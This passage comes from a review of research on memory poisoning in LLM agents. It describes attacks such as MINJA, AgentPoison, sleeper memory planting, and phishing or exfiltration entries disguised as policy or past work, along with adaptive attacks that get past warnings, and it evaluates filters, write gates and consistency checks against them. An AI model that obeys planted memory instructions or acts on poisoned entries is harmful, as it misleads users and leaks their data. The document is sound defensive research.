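| 1 and 2 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 to 4, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a recall of 83.2% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, but no single configuration achieved both. The full pipeline flagged 3.5% of the harmless trigger-word texts. Claude Haiku 4.5, used alone as a judge, had the same false positive rate and higher recall on both kinds of attack. So Aegis is a respectable injection filter, but most of its ability comes from the language model in its last stage.

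Karunanidhi built the poisoned entries from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. A language model received 120 of the questions with their true answers. For each question, it invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. In one example, the user has 20 playlists on Spotify, but the assistant in the planted exchange confirms that there are 15. The resulting 360 poisoned entries made up about 1.2% of the memory.

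Aegis's screening blocked none of the poisoned entries. When Aegis loaded the benchmark's genuine conversations, the same screening had blocked 109 harmless entries out of 124,462 because they contained strings shaped like passwords.

Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The search returned 15 entries per question, and on average three of them were poisoned, as many as the attacker had planted for each question. A poisoned entry ranked first every time. Karunanidhi concludes that the defence has to come from retrieval, and so tested ranking entries by source.

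#### Does a better filter exist?

Karunanidhi argues that no improvement to the text filter would help, because the filter could detect that 15 is the wrong number of playlists only if it already had the right number, "at which point it would not need the memory".

The argument is convincing for a filter that receives only the new entry. It is weaker for write gates in general, because the system already holds the user's history. In this experiment, the genuine conversations were in memory, so a gate that searched them before accepting the new entry could have found the earlier answer and detected the conflict.

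Finding a conflict doesn't show which claim is right, however. People add playlists, move house and change their minds, and 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test whether a system updates its information about the user. A gate that rejected every contradiction would leave the agent with outdated memories. It could instead hold the new claim back or ask the user, which is weaker but still useful. The approach also fails when the memory contains nothing on the subject.

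The paper also claims that no lexical, structural or stylistic feature separates the poison from a true memory. That is plausible for a single sentence, but Karunanidhi did not test it on the set of 360. One language model wrote all of them, in groups of three that repeat the same fact and reuse the wording of a likely question. A classifier trained on such groups might well recognise them. A careful attacker could vary the style, so the classifier would be a poor long-term defence. Even so, the zero measures only what Aegis looks for, not everything detectable in the text. The same caution applies to forged reasoning traces, which *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) tries to catch by their structure because keyword rules have little to match.

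Karunanidhi ran only Aegis on the poisoned entries, and tested Llama Prompt Guard 2 and the other detectors only on standard collections. Those detectors look for instructions, so they would probably miss a false number of playlists, but this is an inference from their purpose.

The developers tested their own product, so caution is warranted, mainly about the comparison with rivals and the two favorable numbers in the abstract. The main finding is less of a concern because it reflects badly on the product. The attacker also did not adapt to the filter. That would normally make a filter look better than it is, but this one performed so poorly that an adaptive attack could hardly have lowered its result.

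### Poison that looks like policy or experience

There is a large middle ground between an explicit command and a bare false fact. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MPBench to explore it in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The benchmark contains 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. The attacks arrive in documents, emails, web pages and other outside material. The attacker doesn't share a memory with the victim and can't type into the conversation.

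Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels, or ways in which material gets from a conversation into long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- **Standing policy.** The developer's system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the agent decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the conversation gets too long or ends, the agent summarises it and stores the summary.
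- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up what it did as a reusable skill.

Only an explicit-instruction attack needs a command to store something. Dash and colleagues call an attack *strong-signal* if its text has patterns that a classifier could pick out, such as "remember for future sessions". In a *weak-signal* attack, the text looks like a fact, a record of past work or a step in a routine. One example is a network guide that describes re-entering one's password at an outside address as standard procedure. Another is a fake record of a successful task that includes fetching a configuration file from the attacker's server. The fake record resembles a poisoned entry in EHRAgent, since the agent reuses it as an example of how to do such work.

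They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. What they call attack success is the share of attacks that the agent stores. They then measured how often a stored entry influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that went all the way:

| Attack | Signal | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored and later used | Stored by Hermes | Stored and later used |
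|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | Strong | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition aimed at the summary | Strong | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact or policy | Weak | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Fake record of past work | Weak | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

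How often a false policy affected later behaviour depended heavily on the agent's design. With the same underlying model, it happened in about one case in 200 on OpenClaw and in more than one in four on Hermes. Hermes saves material more readily and puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

#### Four filters on MPBench

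Dash and colleagues then tested four existing prompt-injection defences. These ranged in size from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to PromptArmor, which uses a general language model with 70 billion. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
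|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

No defence flagged even half of the weak-signal attacks. This is the clearest evidence so far that filters for hidden instructions often miss poisoned entries that contain no such instructions.

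In Dash and colleagues' own results, PromptArmor flagged weak-signal attacks about 40 times as often as harmless text. This contradicts their further claim that such attacks are "semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content". The claim fits the results for DataFilter and CommandSans better, since both flagged harmless texts even more often than weak-signal attacks.

The attacks in MPBench have aims such as stealing passwords, leaking data and skipping security checks. A guide that sends employees to an unfamiliar address to re-enter their passwords contains no command to the agent, but people trained to recognize phishing might find it suspicious, and a language model can apply the same general knowledge. That knowledge doesn't help when the only thing wrong is the number of playlists or the file in which a patient's weight is stored. "Weak-signal" entries therefore vary considerably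 in how hard they are to detect, and MPBench's 42.5% is probably too optimistic for a well-written bridging step.

Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%, but it also raised the false positive rate. Dash and colleagues say that accuracy did not meaningfully improve, which understates the change. The improvement in detection may not carry over to real attacks, though, because Llama 3.1 70B generated the benchmark from templates, and a retrained classifier can learn the templates' patterns. PromptArmor also runs on Llama 3.1 70B, which may have affected its score.

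An injection filter substantially reduces the total damage, but it also makes weak-signal attacks the better choice for an attacker. On Hermes without a filter, strong-signal attacks succeeded from start to finish 56% of the time on average, compared with 30% for weak-signal ones. If PromptArmor blocked everything it flagged, and the attacks it missed were as effective as the others, strong-signal attacks would succeed about 9% of the time and weak-signal attacks about 17%.

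In several of the benchmark's settings, including email and web browsing, the poisoned text arrived as a block labelled as untrusted data rather than through a real tool call. The route may matter, because *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that poisoned entries from tool results and other agents misled the victim more often than entries from a user's own messages. A filter that screens only what users type would miss the more dangerous routes.

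### Poison that waits

In memory poisoning, the attack and the harm happen at different times. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot observe both, but it may not need to if one of them contains enough evidence.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning, an attack on assistants that remember facts about their user. The user asks the assistant about a document with a hidden passage that gets it to store a made-up fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drinks. The false memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on the subject.

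The researchers had one language model propose templates for the attack passage and another criticise the failures, over many rounds. They then combined the best template with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of these, 500 aimed to change what the assistant tells the user and 200 aimed to change what it does with tools. When the assistant managed its own memory, the attack planted the false memories about what to tell the user in 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5, 95.0% on Kimi K2.6 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the false memories about tool use, the rates were 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5%, respectively.

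#### Dormant until the subject comes up

In later conversations on a related subject, a separate model that selected memories picked the planted one at least 90% of the time. On unrelated subjects, it picked it in 3% to 8% of conversations and 13% to 18% of tool-using tasks. Once a planted memory was in the prompt of a related tool-using task, it led to the behaviour the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

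Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the steps of the attack, from the document to the final behaviour. For related subjects, the whole attack worked in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of tool-using tasks, but for unrelated subjects it worked in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of tasks. An operator who suspects an attack and tests the assistant with a few random questions will therefore probably find nothing wrong.

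#### Catching it at the start

The stored memory can be as bland as a real preference, but the document that delivers it has to contain an instruction that gets the assistant to write the memory. This gives a filter a good opportunity to catch the attack. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 26B, a language model much smaller than the assistants under attack, scanned documents for such passages and scored above 0.96 at locating them.

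They also tried changing the assistant's instructions. One defence used an automatic method called GEPA to refine a warning against storing memories from outside content. Another combined a simpler warning with tags around all untrusted text, a technique known as spotlighting. An adaptive attacker then rewrote the passage with knowledge of the defence. The table gives the share of the 500 conversational memories that the attack planted:

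| Assistant | No defence | GEPA warning | GEPA warning, adaptive attack | Warning and tags, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

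For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8% but its table gives 25.2%. Either way, a defence that looked almost perfect against a fixed attack failed badly on some models when the attacker adapted. But for five of the six assistants, one of the two defences kept the adaptive attack below 4%. A developer who tests several defences on the actual model can apparently do quite well, though a more persistent attacker might find a way around the best one.

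Evidence from models' internal activity supports the idea that the document delivering the poison can be recognised. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on this activity as the models read documents. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 at separating poisoned documents from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have. It also detects a passage by its effect on the model as it is read, so it offers no obvious help with a false fact that contains no instruction.

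#### Rewriting before storage

Some memory systems have a language model rewrite content before saving it, which can act as an accidental filter. *MEMSAD* reports that rewriting by a system called Mem0 reduced AgentPoison's retrieval success to zero, because it destroyed the optimised wording the attack depends on. Rewriting takes about three seconds per entry.

Attacks in plainer language survive rewriting better. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on several agents whose memories covered a simulated working week. The agents stored 98% of the malicious content on average, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, stored less than all of it. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate memory manager decide what to save, the sleeper attack planted 75.0% of the conversational memories with GPT-5.5 and 86.4% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.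 A summary can drop a strange string of characters but keep the false claim, and may make the claim look tidier.

#### When no single step looks wrong

The sleeper attack has a single harmful step, when the assistant reads the document, but other attacks spread the damage over several steps. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. They covered four types: chain poisoning, rewriting the agent's policies, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. Backdoors and slow drift could get past evaluations of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

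The account is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often a step-by-step filter would fail. But slow drift is harder for filters to catch than a sleeper memory, because there may be no document to scan and no single entry suspicious enough to refuse.

*DriftGuard* (2026) measures how a retrieved memory changes the agent's behaviour instead of judging how suspicious its text looks. The most direct way to do this is to rerun the task without that memory and compare the results. An agent that retrieves four entries needs four extra runs per question, each with its own reasoning and tool calls. This method could expose a poisoned entry whose text looks ordinary, but a large effect doesn't prove that an entry is poisoned, because good memories are also supposed to change what the agent does.

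## Experiments with write gates and ratings

Evidence from outside the text could help a write gate expose a false statement in ordinary words, as long as the attacker can't supply the evidence too. Write gates can use several kinds:

| Basis for storing an entry | Who or what supplies it | How an attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Usually the person who asked the question | Give high ratings to poisoned runs |
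| Task success | A test or a known correct answer | Pick tasks whose results are hard to check |
| Trust score | A language model, often with fixed rules | Word the entry so that the model finds it sound |
| Narrow write policy | The developer | Plant an entry of a permitted kind |
| Human confirmation | A user or a reviewer | Plant a claim that this person can't judge |
| Outside record | A database, catalogue or official list | Make a claim that no record covers |

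### When the attacker gives the rating

Dong and colleagues describe a general agent that uses the user's feedback after each task to decide whether to store the run. They call this common practice and cite ChatGPT, Alexa and the driverless-car company Waymo. Only one of the three agents they attacked, the shopping agent RAP, had such a rule. It stored only correctly executed purchases, yet the attack succeeded on 77.4% of victim queries with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o.

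The rule fails because the person who typed the query also judges the purchase. Suppose the attacker asks for a toothbrush and the agent, following earlier poisoned entries, buys floss picks. An honest shopper would complain, but the attacker wanted the floss picks and reports a success, so the agent stores the run as a good example of how to buy a toothbrush. An impartial judge who saw only the query and the purchase would presumably have rejected the run. The experiment's rule must have let some such runs through, because the attack still reached later victims.

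The two success rates don't show how much the gate helped, which would take a comparison with a copy of RAP that stores everything. The gate probably does help, because a victim who wanted a toothbrush and got floss picks will rate the purchase badly, which keeps that run out of memory. In an agent that saves every run, each misled victim adds another bad example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* calls this error propagation and reports it even without an attacker. Agents copied mistakes from retrieved entries, stored the results, and later copied those too.

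### Ratings from other people and later outcomes

Other users could give more honest ratings, but they can't rate an entry before it goes into memory, because only the person who asked the question has seen the answer. They can rate it once the agent has used it to answer one of their own questions, so their ratings decide whether it stays in memory.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested a rule of this type, again without an attacker. Let f be the number of times the agent has retrieved an entry, and let Φ₁ to Φ_f be the scores of the runs in which it did so. The agent deletes the entry if

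f > n and (Φ₁ + … + Φ_f) / f ≤ β

where n is a minimum number of retrievals and β is the lowest acceptable average. The minimum keeps one unlucky run from condemning a good entry. It also means that a poisoned entry can mislead several people before the agent deletes it.

An attacker can greatly increase the number of victims it takes to bring a poisoned entry's average score down to the threshold β. In MINJA, the attacker's later queries retrieve entries from earlier ones, so a poisoned entry can build up a good record before any victim's query retrieves it. Suppose β is 0.5 and the agent retrieves the entry in 15 of the attacker's runs, each with a score of 1. If every victim's run scores 0, it takes 15 victims to bring the average down to 0.5. Counting each account's average only once would fix this example, because one attacker and one victim already average 0.5. The attacker would then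 need more accounts to keep the average above β.

A bad outcome also counts against every entry in the prompt. EHRAgent retrieves four entries at a time, so one poisoned entry can lower the scores of three harmless ones, although those scores should recover if prompts that include the harmless entries without the poisoned one have good outcomes.

None of this helps if the victims can't tell that anything went wrong. A clinician who receives another patient's weight may well rate the answer highly.

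A hospital could accept ratings only from authenticated staff, which would keep out strangers and make it harder to create fake raters, but wouldn't stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login. The hospital could also require someone other than the query's author to rate the run, with the patient's record open for comparison. That would be a much stronger check, but it's closer to a manual review than a thumbs-up button and would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

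### How reliable the judge has to be

A gate's judge makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared four storage rules on EHRAgent, on a driving agent, and on an agent that classifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The strict rule simulated a human reviewer by comparing each output with the correct answer.

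| Storage rule | EHRAgent accuracy | EHRAgent entries at the end | Driving success | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never add anything | 16.9% | 100 | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 2,411 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a model approves | 31.4% | 1,881 | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict rule | 38.9% | 1,012 | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The model judge more than doubled EHRAgent's accuracy compared with storing everything. But EHRAgent answered about 750 of its 2,392 tasks correctly under this rule, while its memory grew by 1,781 entries, so at least 1,031 of the new entries (58%) must have contained wrong answers. A gate this loose can be well worth having against ordinary mistakes and still be easy for an attacker to pass, because an attacker needs to get only a few entries through.

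The deletion rule had the same weakness. When the scores came from the correct answers, deletion raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they came from the model judge, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and also lowered the driving agent's success rate. According to the paper, a judge with little knowledge of the task can delete good examples. An attacker who can submit false ratings could presumably use the rule to delete correct entries about a victim that would otherwise compete with the poisoned ones.

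A judge can do better on a narrower question. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose asking the model K times whether the source context c supports a candidate fact m. The gate stores the fact if the average support score is above a threshold τ:

(s₁(m, c) + … + s_K(m, c)) / K > τ

Zhang and Li's gate reduced false entries on every benchmark with all four models they tried. It also rejected some true facts, mostly ones that the source only implied. But they built it to catch facts that the model makes up, and in a poisoning attack the false claim is already in the source. A poisoned document contains the attacker's claim, just as a MINJA query states that patient A's data is under patient B. The gate would probably give entries based on either one a high score, because it checks whether the agent reported its source faithfully, not whether the source is true.

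### A trust score with access to the answers

Sunil and colleagues tested a more elaborate gate on EHRAgent. It gives every candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1 as follows:

1. A guard, running on the same model as the agent, assesses whether the code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one.
2. Further checks adjust the score. They compare the answer with the dataset's labels, look for dangerous code, and search for phrases such as "Refer X to Y". The system can also rerun the code in an isolated environment.
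3. The agent stores the entry if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.
4. At retrieval, the score falls with the entry's age. The agent ignores entries below a threshold and ranks the others by both trust and similarity to the question.

The first two steps use the correct answers, which a working hospital agent wouldn't have, because clinicians would be asking it for them. The experiment should therefore have been an easy case for the defence.

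With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, scoring them between 0 and 0.4. Only two corresponded to queries from the set of 101 attacks. Sunil and colleagues think the guard had probably stopped many of the other attacks earlier, and they acknowledge that the gate also rejected harmless entries. Rejecting every candidate left the memory empty, which prevented poisoning but also made the memory useless to the agent.

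Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 151 candidates. The gate accepted 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and rejected 69 with scores from 0.28 to 0.40. Of the 82 accepted entries, 54 were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues don't say how many of the 69 rejected entries were poisoned, but the totals limit the possibilities. If each of the 101 attack queries produced at most one candidate, then at most 47 rejected entries were poisoned and at least 22 were harmless:

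- recall: at most 47 / (54 + 47) ≈ 47%
- false positive rate: at least 22 / (28 + 22) = 44%

On that assumption, the gate did hardly better than chance. The clear gap between the scores of accepted and rejected entries was misleading because it didn't correspond to the difference between harmless and poisoned entries.

Sunil and colleagues blame an overconfident model and conclude that the system worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter". Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because all 54 poisoned entries contained instructions marked "Knowledge:", a word on the keyword list they describe for their input filter. A fixed rule rejecting that word would have kept out all of them, at least until an attacker chose a different word.

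It's also strange that a system that compares answers with the correct ones would give a perfect score to runs that used the wrong patient's data. Perhaps the agent ignored the false instruction in some runs and looked up the right patient. Such an entry would pair a suspicious question with correct code, and might do little harm later. Sunil and colleagues classified these entries by their text and don't report how many later users they misled, so the 54 contaminated entries can't be counted as 54 successful attacks.

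#### What decay adds

Lowering the score with age did nothing in this experiment. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, the agent would still have used all 82 accepted entries.

Suppose a score loses 1% of its value each day. An entry that starts at 1.0 takes 69 days to fall below 0.5, and a harmless entry stored on the same day disappears with it. Decay therefore limits how long an old attack lasts, but it doesn't help the agent tell poisoned entries from harmless ones. Dong and colleagues also point out that the attacker can plant entries immediately before the victim's query, leaving no time for decay.

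#### The missing moderation results

Sunil and colleagues also designed a defence based on input and output moderation. They planned to test each filter alone and both together, which would have directly measured how well moderation works against this type of attack, but they reported results only for the trust-score defence.

### Gates without the answers

*MemPoison* later tested versions of both defences on a benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases, with ten models as agents. None of its defences had access to the correct answers or to labels showing which entries were poisoned.

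The benchmark has three levels of attack. In the simplest, one entry contains the whole lie, such as a claim that a company's software has moved to the attacker's address. A split attack spreads the lie over several entries. One mentions that there are two environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. A dormant entry takes effect only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the end-of-month financial report.

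| Defence | Attack success, all cases | Single entry | Split attack | Dormant entry | Accuracy with clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 93.6% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Check against trusted entries | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |

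Both defences that Sunil and colleagues had proposed roughly halved attack success without access to the answers. They had done much worse in the original experiment with Gemini. A small language model did better still when it judged each candidate memory with a source label and a summary of the existing memory. Many attacks in the benchmark involve suspicious addresses or secret copies of messages, which give the judge more evidence than a wrong patient number would.

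Split attacks are hard to catch with a gate that decides on one entry at a time. The gate can compare the third piece with the first two, but it has to decide before the agent uses all three together. Split attacks are also harder to carry out, because the agent has to retrieve the pieces together.

The last column of the table, accuracy with a clean memory, leaves out the main drawback of the gates because it doesn't measure how often the check against trusted entries would reject an honest update. The researchers measured this accuracy with only the original harmless background loaded, and the check admits that background automatically.

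In a separate control experiment, a gate that rejected every update cut attack success to 3.7%, lower than any defence in the table. But the agent's accuracy was 2.2% when it needed information from a legitimate update.

### The cost when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences in ordinary use. It used 150 turns from each of five long conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, and 255 questions in total. Each set-up ran three times. The agent, the search and the questions stayed the same, and only the defence changed.

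Three of the defences were write gates. One searched each turn for eight patterns typical of injections, one blocked turns that did not come from the user, and one asked the agent's own model whether a turn was suspicious. The fourth was a read-time check, which asked the same model whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question.

| Defence | Harmless items withheld | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
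|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Source check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Model checks each turn | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Model checks each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 retrievals | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 retrievals | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the 95% intervals ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The gains are no more reliable. Blocking even one turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards, and Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. On one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points with the source check even though it hadn't blocked anything.

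Many of the read-time check's mistakes also did not show up in accuracy. The check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator who did not know how the agent had answered reviewed 50 of the withheld memories and found good grounds for withholding only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The agent usually had enough other memories to answer without them. The read-time check also had less information than a write gate, since it received a short extracted memory without the question or the original turn.

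An earlier version of the study put the loss from the read-time check at 4.4 points, but it had accidentally run the defended and undefended agents on different models. Bhowmik later found that the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 were too small to distinguish from zero. Any evaluation of a defence that comes with its own model could contain the same error.

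These results are encouraging for light checks on everyday conversation, but the study contained no attacks, so they don't show that effective gates need little compute. The source check couldn't have blocked anything, because the dataset doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. The pattern search takes almost no compute, but a MINJA query or a false number of playlists would probably match none of its eight patterns and pass.

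A stricter filter can reduce success on harmless tasks far more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, in which a detector's false alarms lowered GPT-4o's success on such tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Narrow policies and human confirmation

A developer can also restrict what the agent may store. Dash and colleagues call precise write policies the simplest first line of defence, citing their comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes. On the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, OpenClaw stored 34.3% of the poisoned items and Hermes stored 68.3%.

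The comparison supports storing less, but it doesn't test a precise storage policy. OpenClaw's instructions are vague, telling the agent to save relevant or important information. Hermes also summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives attacks aimed at the summary more chances to work. A proper test would change only the storage policy. Pulipaka and colleagues came closer by testing warnings against storing memories from outside content, although adaptive attacks got past the warnings on some models.

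Such a policy suits an assistant that remembers facts about one user, because those facts shouldn't come from a web page. It's harder to write one for EHRAgent, because the agent has to store questions, reasoning and code to be useful, and a MINJA entry consists of the same things. The hospital could forbid any stored statement about where a patient's data is kept. That would keep out the bridging step, but the agent might still save code that looks up patient B for a question about patient A, unless the gate compares the patient numbers in the question and the code.

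Asking the user to confirm each memory entry helps against some attacks but not others. It doesn't help against MINJA, where the user is the attacker and will confirm the poisoned entries. It can help against the sleeper attack, where the user is honest and the attacker acts only through a document. If the assistant asks "Should I remember that you prefer this brand of drinks?", the user knows the answer better than any filter could. But the same user may not know whether a network guide describes the company's real password procedure.

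The request also has to show the user what the agent is about to store. Otherwise an attacker can use the user's ordinary "yes" to something else as approval, as in Dash and colleagues' tests. A separate window with the exact text and its source would make this much harder, but a user who sees it 30 times a day will probably stop reading it.

### Checking a claim against a record

The database check that Sunil and colleagues suggest relies on records that an attacker cannot change. In the hospital example, it could work like this:

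1. The gate finds that an entry answers a question about patient A with data from patient B.
2. It looks for an official record that the hospital merged A into B. If there is one, it stores the entry.
3. If there isn't one and patient A has data under A's own number, it rejects the entry.
4. If patient A has no data at all, it holds the entry for a person to review.

This would catch the basic patient-swapping attack, however convincing its wording, because the attacker can't create the missing merger record by talking to the agent. It could also let through true redirections that a text-only filter would have to block. The first step should compare the question with the code as well as search for suspicious sentences, or an attacker could evade it by leaving the explanation out of the final entry.

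The check is only as reliable as the hospital's records. If staff merged two files without recording it, the gate rejects a true entry. A patient who arrived this morning may have no data yet, which gives an attacker a believable reason to send the agent elsewhere.

Other kinds of entry have different records, or none:

| Planted claim | Record to check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushes are out of stock | The shop's catalogue | Stock may change after the check |
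| Staff renew passwords at an outside address | The company's list of approved addresses | The list may be incomplete |
| The user has 15 playlists | The music account, if the agent has access | Many personal facts have no such account |
| The user prefers a certain brand | None, apart from asking the user | The user may have forgotten or changed their mind |
| "Security" is an unsafe word, so the agent should encrypt its answer | None | The developer needs a rule against such instructions |

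Without an outside record, a gate can fall back on trusted entries already in memory. The check of this kind in *MemPoison* calculates a risk score for each new entry:

r = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a is the new entry's overlap in wording with a trusted entry, s indicates a mismatch in details such as web or email addresses, and u indicates words such as "replace" or "switch". The gate scores the new entry against every trusted one and rejects it if the highest score is above 0.58.

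The formula explains why the check did so well on single entries. A claim that the company's software has moved to a new address scores 0.55 for its mismatched address and update language, and a little shared wording then pushes it over the threshold. But a notice about a real move gets the same score. A false fact with neither an address nor an update word can score at most 0.45, so the check always lets it in. The sentence "You have 15 playlists" would pass even if a trusted entry lists 20, unless the check compares plain numbers.

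The check also depends on which entries the developer trusts at the start. In the benchmark, these came from a clean background that the attacker couldn't change. A deployed agent may have to build its trusted entries from ordinary use. If it treats everything already stored as trusted, a false entry that arrives first can become the reference, and the gate may reject a later correction.

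## Experiments that compare entries or inspect their structure

The defence in *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the retrieved entries with one another, so it needs no set of trusted entries. It relies on the assumption that most of an agent's memory is harmless. If one of four retrieved entries leads to a different line of reasoning from the other three, it is probably the poisoned one, even when its text looks ordinary.

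### How A-MemGuard finds the odd one out

A-MemGuard is a read-time check with five steps:

1. The agent retrieves K entries for a new question. K was 4 in most of the experiments.
2. A language model answers the question once for each entry, using only that entry. It then reduces each answer to a *reasoning path*, a chain of people, places or things and the relations between them.
3. A model acting as a judge receives the question and all K paths, and marks each path as consistent or inconsistent.
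4. The agent plans its answer with only the entries whose paths were consistent.
5. The system saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent looks for lessons that resemble its plan. If it finds any, it revises the plan with a warning not to repeat those mistakes.

In symbols, the agent keeps entry i if

D(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

where ρᵢ is the path from entry i, D measures how far that path diverges from the whole set, and τ is a threshold. In the main version, the judge's yes or no replaces both D and τ.

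Wei and colleagues give an example from the question-answering version of MINJA, in which the agent is asked what is essential to societal security. Two entries lead to "identity", a poisoned one leads to changing the answer letter, and a harmless one leads to a point about sovereignty. The judge rejects the poisoned entry and the agent answers correctly, but the judge also rejects the harmless entry about sovereignty for being less relevant.

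The judge's prompt asks about safety as well as consistency, so some of the effect could come from checking each path for harmful content. Wei and colleagues tested this on EHRAgent with a small Llama model. Attack success was 36.2% with the full system and 38.3% without the safety question. It rose to 71.3% when they removed both the comparison and the lessons, leaving a judge that only looked for harmful content. Attack success was 40.6% when they removed only the lessons, so most of the protection came from comparing entries. Removing the lessons had a larger effect on harmless questions, where accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.3%.

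### How well the comparison worked

The main tests used AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack, on EHRAgent and an agent that answers yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA benchmark. DPR and REALM are methods of searching the memory.

| Model and search method | EHRAgent: poisoned entry retrieved | EHRAgent: attack succeeds in the final result | StrategyQA: attack succeeds in the final result |
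|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% |

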